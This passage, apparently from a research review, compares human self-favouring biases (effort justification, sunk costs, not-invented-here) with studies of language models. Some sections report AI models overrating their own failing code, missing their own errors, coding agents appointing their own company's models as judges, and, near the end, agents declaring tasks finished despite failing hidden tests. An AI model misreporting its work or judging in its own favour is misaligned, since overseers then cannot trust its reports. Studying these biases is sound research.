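A model may also overlook an error in its own reply that it would point out in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took questions such as "What is 1 + 1?" and inserted a wrong answer either into the user's message or into the model's reply, then let the model continue. Other tests used longer maths solutions, including some with mistakes that language models had really made. The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

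Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Unlike a request for a rating, the test doesn't ask the model to check anything. When a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model has to respond, and a correction is the obvious response. When the same sentence is in the model's own reply, the model can stop there, even though it might well give the answer a low score if asked. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the role attached to the text from the effect of its place in the conversation.

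Inserted errors also exaggerate how often the problem occurs. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected mistakes as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, though they may have been unable to catch the rest. Most of the inserted errors were much easier to spot.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix the mistake but didn't do so without the added word. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common datasets of ordinary assistant replies, the typical reply contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while datasets written by reasoning models contain dozens per example. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though almost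 none of the examples were about maths.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, whereas extra reasoning did not reliably prevent the bias in Khullar and colleagues' ratings. The tasks may explain the difference, because a reasoning model has practice at interrupting itself while it works, but it has already finished and submitted a patch from an earlier turn.

### Consistency, training or commitment

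Models may stand by what they have just written because human authors usually do. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested how far this goes by inserting "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measuring how that changed its answer to another question about chess. In three models without assistant training, a "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely for most pairs of questions. But in 15 of the 19 models with that training, it did so for fewer than half of the pairs.

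Some of these reversals make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. Others depended on the prompt. One version of Qwen3-4B moved towards its first answer on 12% of the pairs when the prompt asked it to act as a survey participant, and on 81% when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. Armstrong found that each model recorded its first answer in a similar pattern of internal activity whatever the topic, and removing that pattern eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The earlier answer clearly influences later ones, but a general tendency towards agreement can't explain the direction of the effect. The models were also answering new questions rather than judging their first answers, so the same mechanism may not cause inflated ratings.

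Training on conversations probably accounts for more of the bias. It teaches a model that user messages often contain something to fix, while assistant messages are usually polished and final. Tsui found direct evidence that this distinction matters inside two small models. Shifting their internal activity towards the pattern for user text made them correct more of their own errors. With a strong shift, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes started a new assistant turn before making the correction, as if replying to somebody else. The word "Wait" also led to more corrections, but without producing this shift, so the role of the text can't be the only cause.

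Neither explanation requires the model to be committed to its answer as a person might be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) looked for such a commitment in a guessing game where the model was supposed to have a secret choice in mind. The researchers found no sign of commitment before a choice appeared in the conversation. Once they sampled a choice and added it, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases, and so did its explanations for having chosen it. If the same is true of reviews, a model sticks to the record of its answer, which a developer can remove.

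Existing studies don't explain why Khullar and colleagues found the strongest effect on patches the model had written itself, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large effect with answers they had inserted. The length of the work may matter. A single letter could be anyone's answer, so its position in the conversation is the only clue to who wrote it. A long inserted patch contains many choices the model might not have made, which could reveal that the model didn't write it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that at least one model could notice when someone else had written the opening of its reply. Researchers could test this by inserting lightly edited copies of a model's own patch and measuring how many edits it takes for the bias to disappear.

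People came to like destinations they only believed they had chosen, and models likewise trusted answers they had only apparently given. Both effects vanished when the choice clearly came from a computer or another model. But the human experiments measured taste, which people can change without being wrong, whereas the models became more confident in false answers and gave higher scores to code that failed its tests.

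## Effort justification and sunk costs

A coding agent may work for hours before a developer asks it whether the result is any good. Those hours of work could lead a person to rate the result more highly, and also to stick with a failing plan.

### Cognitive dissonance and the value of hard work

Cognitive dissonance is the usual explanation for choice-supportive bias and the classic one for effort justification. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort whenever their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and that they relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns how dangerous smoking is. The smoker could quit, but is more likely to find fault with the evidence or think of a grandmother who chain-smokes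 at 90.

People cannot take back effort they have already spent, but they can change their opinion of the result. The theory therefore predicts that people will value an outcome more if it took them more effort.

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tested this prediction on 63 college women who had volunteered to join a discussion group about sex. A third of them first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Another third read a few milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then heard a recording that they thought was the group's live discussion, which the experimenters had made as dull as possible. On average, the women rated the discussion 97.6 out of 135 after the severe initiation, 81.8 after the mild one, and 80.2 after none.

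The explicit reading might have made the women more interested in the topic, or they might have been relieved that it was over. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) therefore used electric shocks instead. Severe shocks improved people's opinion of a boring discussion when they had to take the shocks to join the group, but not when the shocks seemed to belong to a separate experiment.

People can also value an object more when they have worked on it. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had some participants assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. Builders offered an average of $0.78 for the box, and non-builders offered $0.48. In another experiment, people who had folded origami animals offered $0.23 for their own work. Other people offered $0.05 for these animals, but $0.27 for animals folded by experts. The builders also expected others to share their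 opinion, which makes this one of the closest human parallels to a model overrating its own draft.

The effect vanished when people built a Lego set and then took it apart. Simple effort justification does not easily explain this, because building something and taking it apart is more work than just building it. The effect also depended on finishing the task. People who completed a box offered $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early offered $0.59, though an unfinished box is also worth less to anyone. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour adds value only when it leads to a successful result.

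The evidence for dissonance theory is weaker than it was. One standard test of the theory is induced compliance, in which people argue for something they don't believe. The theory predicts that people who think they freely agreed to do this will change their attitude more than people who had no choice, because they can't blame anyone else. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees became more favourable to them than participants who wrote about a neutral topic, but having a choice made no significant difference.

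The result of that experiment weakens the case for explaining the effort findings by dissonance. The people who wrote about tuition fees may simply have persuaded themselves with their own arguments. The result doesn't show that effort fails to raise value, because none of the participants went through an initiation or built a box.

### Does a draft gain value from the work behind it?

A model might rate a draft higher because the record shows that the draft took many steps. No one seems to have tested this directly. Malberg and colleagues tested 30 biases, but effort justification wasn't one of them. Researchers studying self-preference have varied the author, position and style of a text, but not the work that went into it.

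The simplest test would show a model the same draft twice, once as the result of one attempt and once as the result of fifty. A higher score for fifty attempts wouldn't be enough to show effort justification, because people also use effort as a sign of quality in other people's work. Kruger and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, found that readers liked a poem more when told that the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. A model could reasonably do the same, so the test also needs a version that credits the draft to another model. Suppose the average scores were:

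| Stated author | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Another model | 6.6 | 6.9 |

Effort justification = (7.6 − 7.0) − (6.9 − 6.6) = 0.3

In this example, fifty attempts raise the judge's score by 0.3 points for another model's draft and by 0.6 for its own. Half of that 0.6 is credit the judge gives for anyone's effort, and only the other half depends on whose effort it was. The judge also scores its own draft 0.4 points higher after a single attempt, which is an ordinary effect of the authorship label.

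Telling a model that a draft took fifty attempts may affect it less than showing it a record of those attempts. A second version of the experiment could put the failed attempts in the model's own turn in one condition and in the user's message in the other, with the same final draft in both. The records would be equally long, so length alone couldn't explain a difference. Seeing the record could also lower the model's rating of the final draft, because 49 failures are good reason to suspect that the fiftieth attempt has problems too.

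### Persisting with a failing plan

A sunk cost is money or time that cannot be recovered. It shouldn't affect whether a person continues with a plan, but it often does. In a 1985 experiment by Arkes and Blumer, some buyers of theatre season tickets received an unexpected discount. Buyers who had paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 for those with a discount, although everyone held the same ticket.

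*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested whether sunk costs affect gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model decided whether to continue with a failing project, with or without a sentence about what had already been invested. The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve versions of the test and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points for people.

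gpt-oss-120B didn't show the sunk cost effect even when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment did change its behavior in a test of conformity. When the prompt didn't name the study, the model never followed a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Solomon Asch's study, the model followed the group 83% of the time. One reason for the difference may be that the sunk cost prompts made the choice too easy, by saying outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

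A person may also persist with a plan because it was their own idea. This is called escalation of commitment, and Barry Staw introduced the standard test for it in 1976. Business students playing a company's financial executive invested $10 million in one of two divisions. They then learned how that division had done over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. Students whose own choice had failed put about $13 million into the same division, while the averages were below $10 million in the other three groups, where the first choice had succeeded or was a predecessor's.

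Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave this task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, 500 times per condition:

| Who made the first investment | How the division did | Second investment in the same division |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Badly | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18 million |
| o4-mini | Well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19 million |

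The model moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more when the failed choice had been its own. Staw found the opposite. But the prompt also told the model, only when it had made the first choice, that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on good judgment. That pressure could explain the extra $0.53 million even if responsibility had no effect.

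In the second experiment, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment alone. In 500 trials, it never supported the executive's plan to put more money into a failing division. It is harder to explain why the model supported moving money out of a successful division 86% of the time, but out of a failing one only 13% of the time. The 86% figure conflicts with the first experiment, in which the model put most of the money into successful divisions. The model was also judging someone else's plan, so the experiment doesn't test attachment to its own.

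In the third experiment, two copies of the model discussed the second investment after a bad result. They put more money into the failing division in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. Barkett and colleagues warn that groups of models may reinforce bad decisions instead of correcting them.

However, the published table gives the consumer division's average share of the money as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, exactly the same as the escalation rates. The two groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the table gives 48.7%. At least one column must be wrong. The experiment also had no condition in which the models inherited the first decision, so it compares ways of organising a discussion rather than degrees of ownership.

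In the fourth experiment, the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. The character owned stock options tied to that division, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials. This shows that a prompt can produce behaviour that looks like escalation. But the experiment had no control condition, and the model may simply have been playing a selfish executive, who might favour the division because of the stock options even without any attachment to past decisions.

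Only the first of the four experiments compares a model's own failed decision with somebody else's. Malberg and colleagues made the same comparison in their tests of business decisions and found a small effect in the same direction as in humans. They described a past decision and evidence that it had been a mistake, then asked how strongly the model intended to change it, from 0% to 100%. One prompt said the model had made the decision, and another said someone else had. They calculated the score as in their endowment test, so a model that reports 80% for another person's decision and 70% for its own scores 0.125.

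GPT-4o's average score for escalation was 0.12, about twice its score for the endowment effect. Averaged over all 20 models, escalation ranked 21st of the 30 biases. Another test gave the model a list of arguments against its own proposal and asked how many were relevant. GPT-4o scored 0.00, so it took the objections as seriously after choosing the proposal as it did before. Most of the 20 models preferred selling an investment that had lost money to selling one that had gained, whereas people tend to keep investments that have lost money.

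*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured persistence through repeated choices, rather than stated intentions, in a task where people tend to keep pursuing a goal after a better one becomes available. For each player, the researchers calculated how valuable switching had to be for the player to be as likely to switch as to continue. Most models differed from the human average, though some came closer than others.

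These tests describe a past decision in a few sentences, while a coding agent has the full record of its work. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated patches they had actually written, so an agent may be more attached to its approach than a model reading a business story. Persistence can also be sensible for an agent, because finishing a half-written program usually takes less work than starting a new one. A fair test would stop an agent partway through a flawed approach and give the same files to a fresh copy of the model. If the first copy continued with the approach more often than the second, the difference would have to come from the record of the work. Giving the second copy the same record, labeled as another agent's, could separate attachment from the effect of useful information in the record.

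### Attitudes after writing an essay

A model that has just argued for a plan might come to think better of it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested a similar effect in GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), using a version of the induced-compliance experiment. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that they were moving on to an unrelated task and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it four questions about Putin's leadership.

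In the first study, with 150 essays, GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after a positive essay than after the control essay, and much lower after a negative one. The second study, with 900 essays, also varied the request. Half the prompts simply demanded a particular essay. The others told the model that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations above or below the overall average:

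| Essay | Model had to write it | Model could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the larger gap was present even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may arise because positive text earlier in a conversation makes a language model more likely to produce positive text later. They argue that this can't explain the rest, because the essay is in the conversation whether or not the model chose to write it. Claude 3.5 rated the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for its ratings hardly changed the effect of choice, so better essays don't explain the rest either. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has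 something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, except that GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations and the user supplied it in others. The ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, including when the entire exchange was sent as a single message. GPT-4o could hardly have been justifying its own behaviour in the conversations where the user supplied the essay.

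This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't depend on authorship, but Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the choice experiment, and the claim about a self depends on that experiment. They point out that small changes in a prompt often have large and unexpected effects on a model, and the two requests did differ in wording. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues answer that they had only said that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also report new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

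The effect of choice has a simpler explanation than a sense of self. An essay is stronger evidence of what its writer thinks if they chose to write it than if they wrote it on request, and a model predicting what the writer would say next should take this into account. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued similarly in 1972 that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would, without needing to feel any discomfort.

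GPT-4o also fits the textbook account of dissonance better than people did in the 39-laboratory test, where choice made no significant difference. If people don't reliably show the effect, calling it distinctively human when a model shows it is odd. GPT-4o may have learned from decades of psychology writing that people who choose to write an essay come to believe it. Lehr and colleagues used an instruction typical of the human experiments, which would have made the pattern easier to reproduce.

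Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, tried to recreate another classic experiment with simulated participants. In the original, from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people turn pegs on a board for half an hour, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the task was fun. People who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because such a small payment didn't justify the lie. Matyas and colleagues raised the payments to $5 and $200 and used Gemma 2, a 2024 open model from Google. One version of the model had no special instructions, while another looked for conflicts between its beliefs and behaviour at each step and tried to resolve them. Ratings of the task ran from −5 to +5:

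| Condition | People in 1959 | Plain Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 with dissonance steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Large payment | −0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| No request to lie | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Plain Gemma 2 rated the task higher after calling it fun, but the size of the payment made little difference. The conversation alone could produce that pattern, because the model had just said something positive about the task. The other version reproduced the human result only after the researchers gave it a lot of help, such as adding memories in which the participant found the task tedious and thought of $5 as very little money. Without such additions, the simulated participants often treated turning pegs as a form of meditation.

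None of these experiments asked a model to rate its own essay. A persuasive proposal can sway any judge who reads it, so a model that likes a plan after arguing for it doesn't necessarily have an ownership bias. Moving the text into the user's message made models less overconfident about their answers, but it would do little to reduce this kind of influence if the result from Cummins and colleagues carries over to proposals. A judge that sees only a neutral summary of the plan, or reads an equally persuasive case against it, might give a more balanced score.

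## Not-invented-here: how outside ideas fare against one's own

A model that overvalues its own draft may also undervalue the alternatives. Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients hints at this, since about two-thirds of the gap between the two labels came from lower scores for work credited to "another language model". Engineers complained about the same habit in people long before anyone tested it, and the best-known study of it measured something else.

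### Research teams that stay together

Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied 50 project teams at a large American corporation's research laboratory. According to engineers' folklore, a team whose membership stays the same for years comes to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field. Katz and Allen expected such teams to talk less with outsiders and perform worse.

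On one randomly chosen day each week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew.

| Team's average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

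Among the 30 teams that had averaged at least 2.5 years together, those with longer tenure also talked less with professionals outside the company. Team members' ages didn't explain the decline in performance. The published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline mainly to less communication within the team and with important outside sources.

None of this shows a bias against outside ideas. Katz and Allen didn't measure what the teams thought of such ideas or whether they rejected any. Members of the long-standing teams also talked less to each other, although a team convinced of its own superiority should have relied on its members more. When scoring a team, managers could also consider how well it cooperated with the rest of the organisation, so a team that talked to fewer people might have scored lower for that reason alone.

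The adjusted figures don't support the theory much either. Among the 12 development projects, the correlation between tenure and performance was −0.39. Adjusting for contact with outside professionals barely changed it (−0.42), while adjusting for contact with other divisions of the same company, such as marketing, weakened it to −0.20. Twelve projects are too few to be conclusive, but the contact that longer-tenured teams lacked seems to have been with other parts of their own company.

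Later researchers define the syndrome more narrowly. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and Piller, 2019) describes it as a persistent decision-making error that comes from a negative attitude to external knowledge. In a 2015 review, Antons and Piller counted knowledge as external if it came from outside a person's own group, for example from another part of the world. Rejecting a bad outside idea is not an error, so a test for the syndrome has to show that people would have accepted the same idea from an insider.

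### How much weight people give to advice

Experiments on advice come closer, because they put a number on how far people move towards someone else's opinion. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the calories in an orange, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. A common measure is:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 50 calories, sees a guess of 90 and settles on 62 has given the advice a weight of 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3. A weight of 0.5 means averaging the two guesses, which usually gives a more accurate answer because their errors partly cancel out.

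Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They also found that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls this underweighting the most consistent finding about how people use advice. The mistake does more harm when there are more advisers. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight.

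People know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the adviser's, so their own can seem better supported. Vanity may have little to do with why they discount advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that discounting looks foolish mainly in the laboratory, where participants would earn more by taking more advice. But they also live in a world where trusting too easily can go very badly.

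Gemma 3 12B did nearly the opposite when Kumaran and colleagues asked it about the latitudes of cities. When its first answer was hidden, the model gave opposing advice more than twice as much weight as it should have.

### Forecasting the success of one's own ideas

Ideas are harder to test than estimates, since most have no correct value to compare them with. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, solved this by using audience reactions to circus acts as the standard. The researchers collected more than 150 videos of acts and asked 339 circus professionals to predict how much audiences would like, share and pay for them. The professionals included creators, who devise acts, and managers, who choose acts for shows. The researchers then compared the predictions with the reactions of 13,248 audience members.

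Creators overestimated how well their own videos would do, but they judged other people's acts more accurately than managers did, especially novel acts, which managers tended to undervalue. A simple not-invented-here bias would have made creators undervalue their rivals' most original work. Lee (2016), in an article for Stanford's business school, adds that most of the managers had once been creators.

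Berg suspected that the difference came from the job. In a follow-up experiment, he randomly assigned some people to think up new products and others to write criteria for judging new products. Both groups then ranked the same four product ideas, which consumers had already rated. Those who had thought up products were more likely to put the best idea first. The best idea was also highly novel, so the experiment favoured anyone open to novelty.

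Fuchs, Sting and colleagues (2019), in *The ideator's bias*, compared forecasts with results inside a company, using employees' suggestions for improving manufacturing. The blog post *Innovators Tend To Overestimate Their Own Ideas* gives the main figures from the study, which covered nearly 1,000 ideas at a European car-parts supplier. Employees overvalued 74% of their ideas and valued 6% correctly. The average error depended heavily on who had the idea:

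| Source of the idea | Average error in its expected value |
|---|---|
| Managers | +42% |
| Front-line workers | −11% |
| People working in groups | +37% |
| People working alone | +4% |

Some overvaluation would appear even without bias. People are more likely to submit an idea when they overestimate it, so submitted ideas should turn out worse than expected on average. But this can't explain why front-line workers undervalued their own ideas. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the pattern to the confidence people draw from their role and their group. However, these two sources of confidence are not additive. Sting, Fuchs and colleagues report in *How To Overcome the Bias We Have Toward Our Own Ideas* that a manager in a team is no more overconfident than a manager working alone.

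People can also underrate their own originality. In a study described by the Advisory Board (2020), a research and consulting firm, students listed uses for an object, and researchers counted an idea as original if few other participants had thought of it. The students systematically underestimated how original their ideas were, though they noticed that their later ideas were more original than their first ones.

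People often overrate their own ideas, but not always, and someone who thinks highly of their own idea can still judge other people's ideas well. Similarly, a model that gives its own proposals high scores might also judge other proposals well.

### Siding with one's own group

Some language models discount outsiders on the basis of a meaningless team colour. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who had all picked the same wrong option. Without group labels, the models dropped the answer they gave when alone and adopted the wrong one 13.3% of the time.

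In the other conditions, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labeled each participant as a member of that group or of another:

| Groups named in the prompt | Followed a wrong majority from its own group | Followed a wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

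Of these six figures, only the 11.8% for human majorities and the 16.4% for majorities from the model's own family don't differ reliably from 13.3%. The second result depends on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which followed unlabelled majorities 40.8% of the time and followed them less often under every label. Without it, the increase for the model's own family is statistically clear.

On average, the models penalised outsiders more than they favoured insiders, as a not-invented-here bias would predict. People react more strongly in both directions. In the 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, people followed a wrong majority 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to the other group.

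But the majority was always wrong, so distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate. The bias reduces accuracy only when the outsiders are right. Soffer and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added one participant who gave the correct answer. Averaged over the three kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time when nobody disagreed with it. This rose to 21.4% when an outsider gave the correct answer, but was 16.4% when a member of their own group did.

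Prompting the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of which group a majority belonged to. They then followed unlabelled majorities 6.7% of the time, majorities from their own group 8.1% and majorities from the other group 5.6%. Many current models reason by default and may therefore show little of this bias. None of the labels credited an answer to the model itself, so a preference for the blue group or for other AI assistants shows favour towards a group rather than towards the model's own answers.

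### A shared taste for machine-written text

Models also favour machine-written text when the author is not identified. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. They worried that AI agents making purchases or other decisions might discriminate against people in general.

The version published in 2025 used 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and the same five models wrote and judged the descriptions. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. Human judges chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time, so quality as people judge it doesn't explain the models' choices.

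These figures come from a re-analysis by Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which asks whether each model liked its own descriptions best. Because every model judged every model's text, a simple subtraction is enough to cancel out both good writers and judges with a general liking for machine text:

Own-model premium = average share of wins before its own model − average share of wins before the other models

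| Descriptions of | Judged by its own model | Judged by other models | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points |
| Research papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points |

To test whether chance could produce such differences, Żatuchin changed which judge counted as each writer's "own" model. There are 120 ways to match five judges with five writers. For products, 29 of these matchings gave a premium at least as large as the real one of 1.3 points, so a premium of that size is not unusual. For films, 8 of the 120 did, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Over all three sets, the premium was 1.9 points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6.

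Individual results could be misleading. Llama 3.1 70B at first seemed to undervalue its own product descriptions by almost 20 points, but in 72% of those pairs its choice depended on the order in which the two texts appeared. In the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions by 1.9 points.

Żatuchin estimates that the data would have revealed a five-point premium 97% of the time, so a smaller one could still exist. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on its business. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. The result doesn't conflict with Pombal and colleagues' finding, from a very different task, that GPT-5 is lenient towards its own failed code. It shows that a model can strongly prefer machine text to human text without especially favouring its own.

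### Ranking research ideas

The models Laurito and colleagues tested preferred machine-written abstracts, but both abstracts in each pair described the same paper. A model could prefer machine wording without rating machine ideas any higher.

The research proposals in Chae and colleagues' second experiment are closer to this report's question, but nobody carried them out, so the experiment couldn't show which scores were right. Berg's method would help. Researchers could collect ideas from people and several models, rewrite them in one style, have each model forecast how well every idea would work, and then try the ideas out.

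Suppose a model forecasts the gain from each idea on some benchmark, and the average results are:

| Source of the ideas | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Other models | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| People | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The model overrates its own ideas by 2.0 points and those of other models by 0.8, so 1.2 points of the overrating depend on the ideas being its own. It also underrates people's ideas, which is consistent with not-invented-here bias. A simple ranking would show that the model put its own ideas first, but not whether it had overrated them, underrated the others, or both.

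### Choosing a company's own tools

A model may favor its own side when it makes choices, even if it doesn't when it gives grades. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes three experiments with two coding agents, which are programs that wrap a model in extra instructions and tools. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. The idea for the experiments came from a university class in which Claude Code had built a panel of models from five companies to advise the students and made Claude its chairman.

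In the first experiment, the agents graded 25 pieces of Python code that the prompt credited at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code credited to its own company. Both gave slightly higher grades to code credited to a person, the reverse of what a bias against outsiders would produce.

The agents then wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. Claude used Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When the prompt described the competitor's tools as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's tools 88% of the time.

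Claude's reasoning in one run explains why. Its instructions included a skill description that mentioned building with Anthropic's tools, and Claude took this as a reason to use them. When Free Systems ran Claude Opus 4.6 without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's tools only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's were better.

In the last experiment, the agents chose which model should judge matters such as contract disputes or election results. When free to choose, Claude and Codex almost always appointed their own models. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude appointed itself in 92% of runs inside Claude Code and in 7% of runs without it. Free Systems made this comparison only for Claude, so Codex's preference for OpenAI could have another cause.

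For Claude at least, most of the favouritism came from text that Anthropic had placed around the model. This resembles the word-pairing experiment by Lehr and colleagues, in which one line about identity changed which company GPT-4o favoured, but Claude had no instruction to prefer Anthropic's tools. A developer who wants an impartial choice of tools or judges would do better to make that choice outside the company's own wrapper.

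### Deference in debates

Some developers have several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own before a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that the copies more often favored their peers' answers than their own, unlike people, who discount advice.

They looked at cases where a debater and its peer had given different answers, and counted how often the debater switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because the debater can also move to a third answer. The prompt either labeled the answers as the debater's own and the peer's, or showed them with no labels:

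Identity bias = (switched − kept, with labels) − (switched − kept, without labels)

A positive result means that the labels made the debater more deferential, and a negative one means that they made it more stubborn.

| Debaters and task | Switched / kept, with labels | Switched / kept, without labels | Identity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80.0% / 19.2% | 51.2% / 48.8% | +58.4 points |
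| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 61.8% / 38.2% | 50.9% / 47.3% | +20.0 points |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 23.3% / 53.5% | 30.2% / 45.9% | −14.5 points |

The debaters were copies of one model, so in any disagreement, one copy's own answer is the other's outside answer, and neither copy has better judgment. Without labels, they should therefore switch about as often as they stay. Qwen2.5-32B fits this almost exactly. Mistral-7B still kept its own answers more often without labels, perhaps because it recognised its own reasoning or favoured one position in the prompt.

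Across five models and four tasks, the labels made debaters more deferential in 18 of 20 cases, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. Much of this deference was harmful. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels from Qwen2.5-32B's debates about medicine, the model gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often.

The models that Soffer and colleagues tested were much harder to sway. They adopted a wrong answer about one time in eight, even though seven participants agreed on it. The questions may explain much of the difference. Copies of one model disagree mainly when the model is unsure, but Soffer and colleagues planted wrong answers to questions that a model might know well.

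A model can show such deference and also the inflated confidence in its own turn that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in Gemma. All the debaters were small models, and most were already old when the debate study appeared, so stronger models may be better at keeping right answers.

### Accepting inherited code

Engineers with a not-invented-here bias tend to throw out a predecessor's work and start again. Coding agents seem to keep inherited work, even when starting again would serve them better. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task finished although its work failed some hidden tests. They then gave another agent the original request and the files the first agent had left, without mentioning the earlier attempt.

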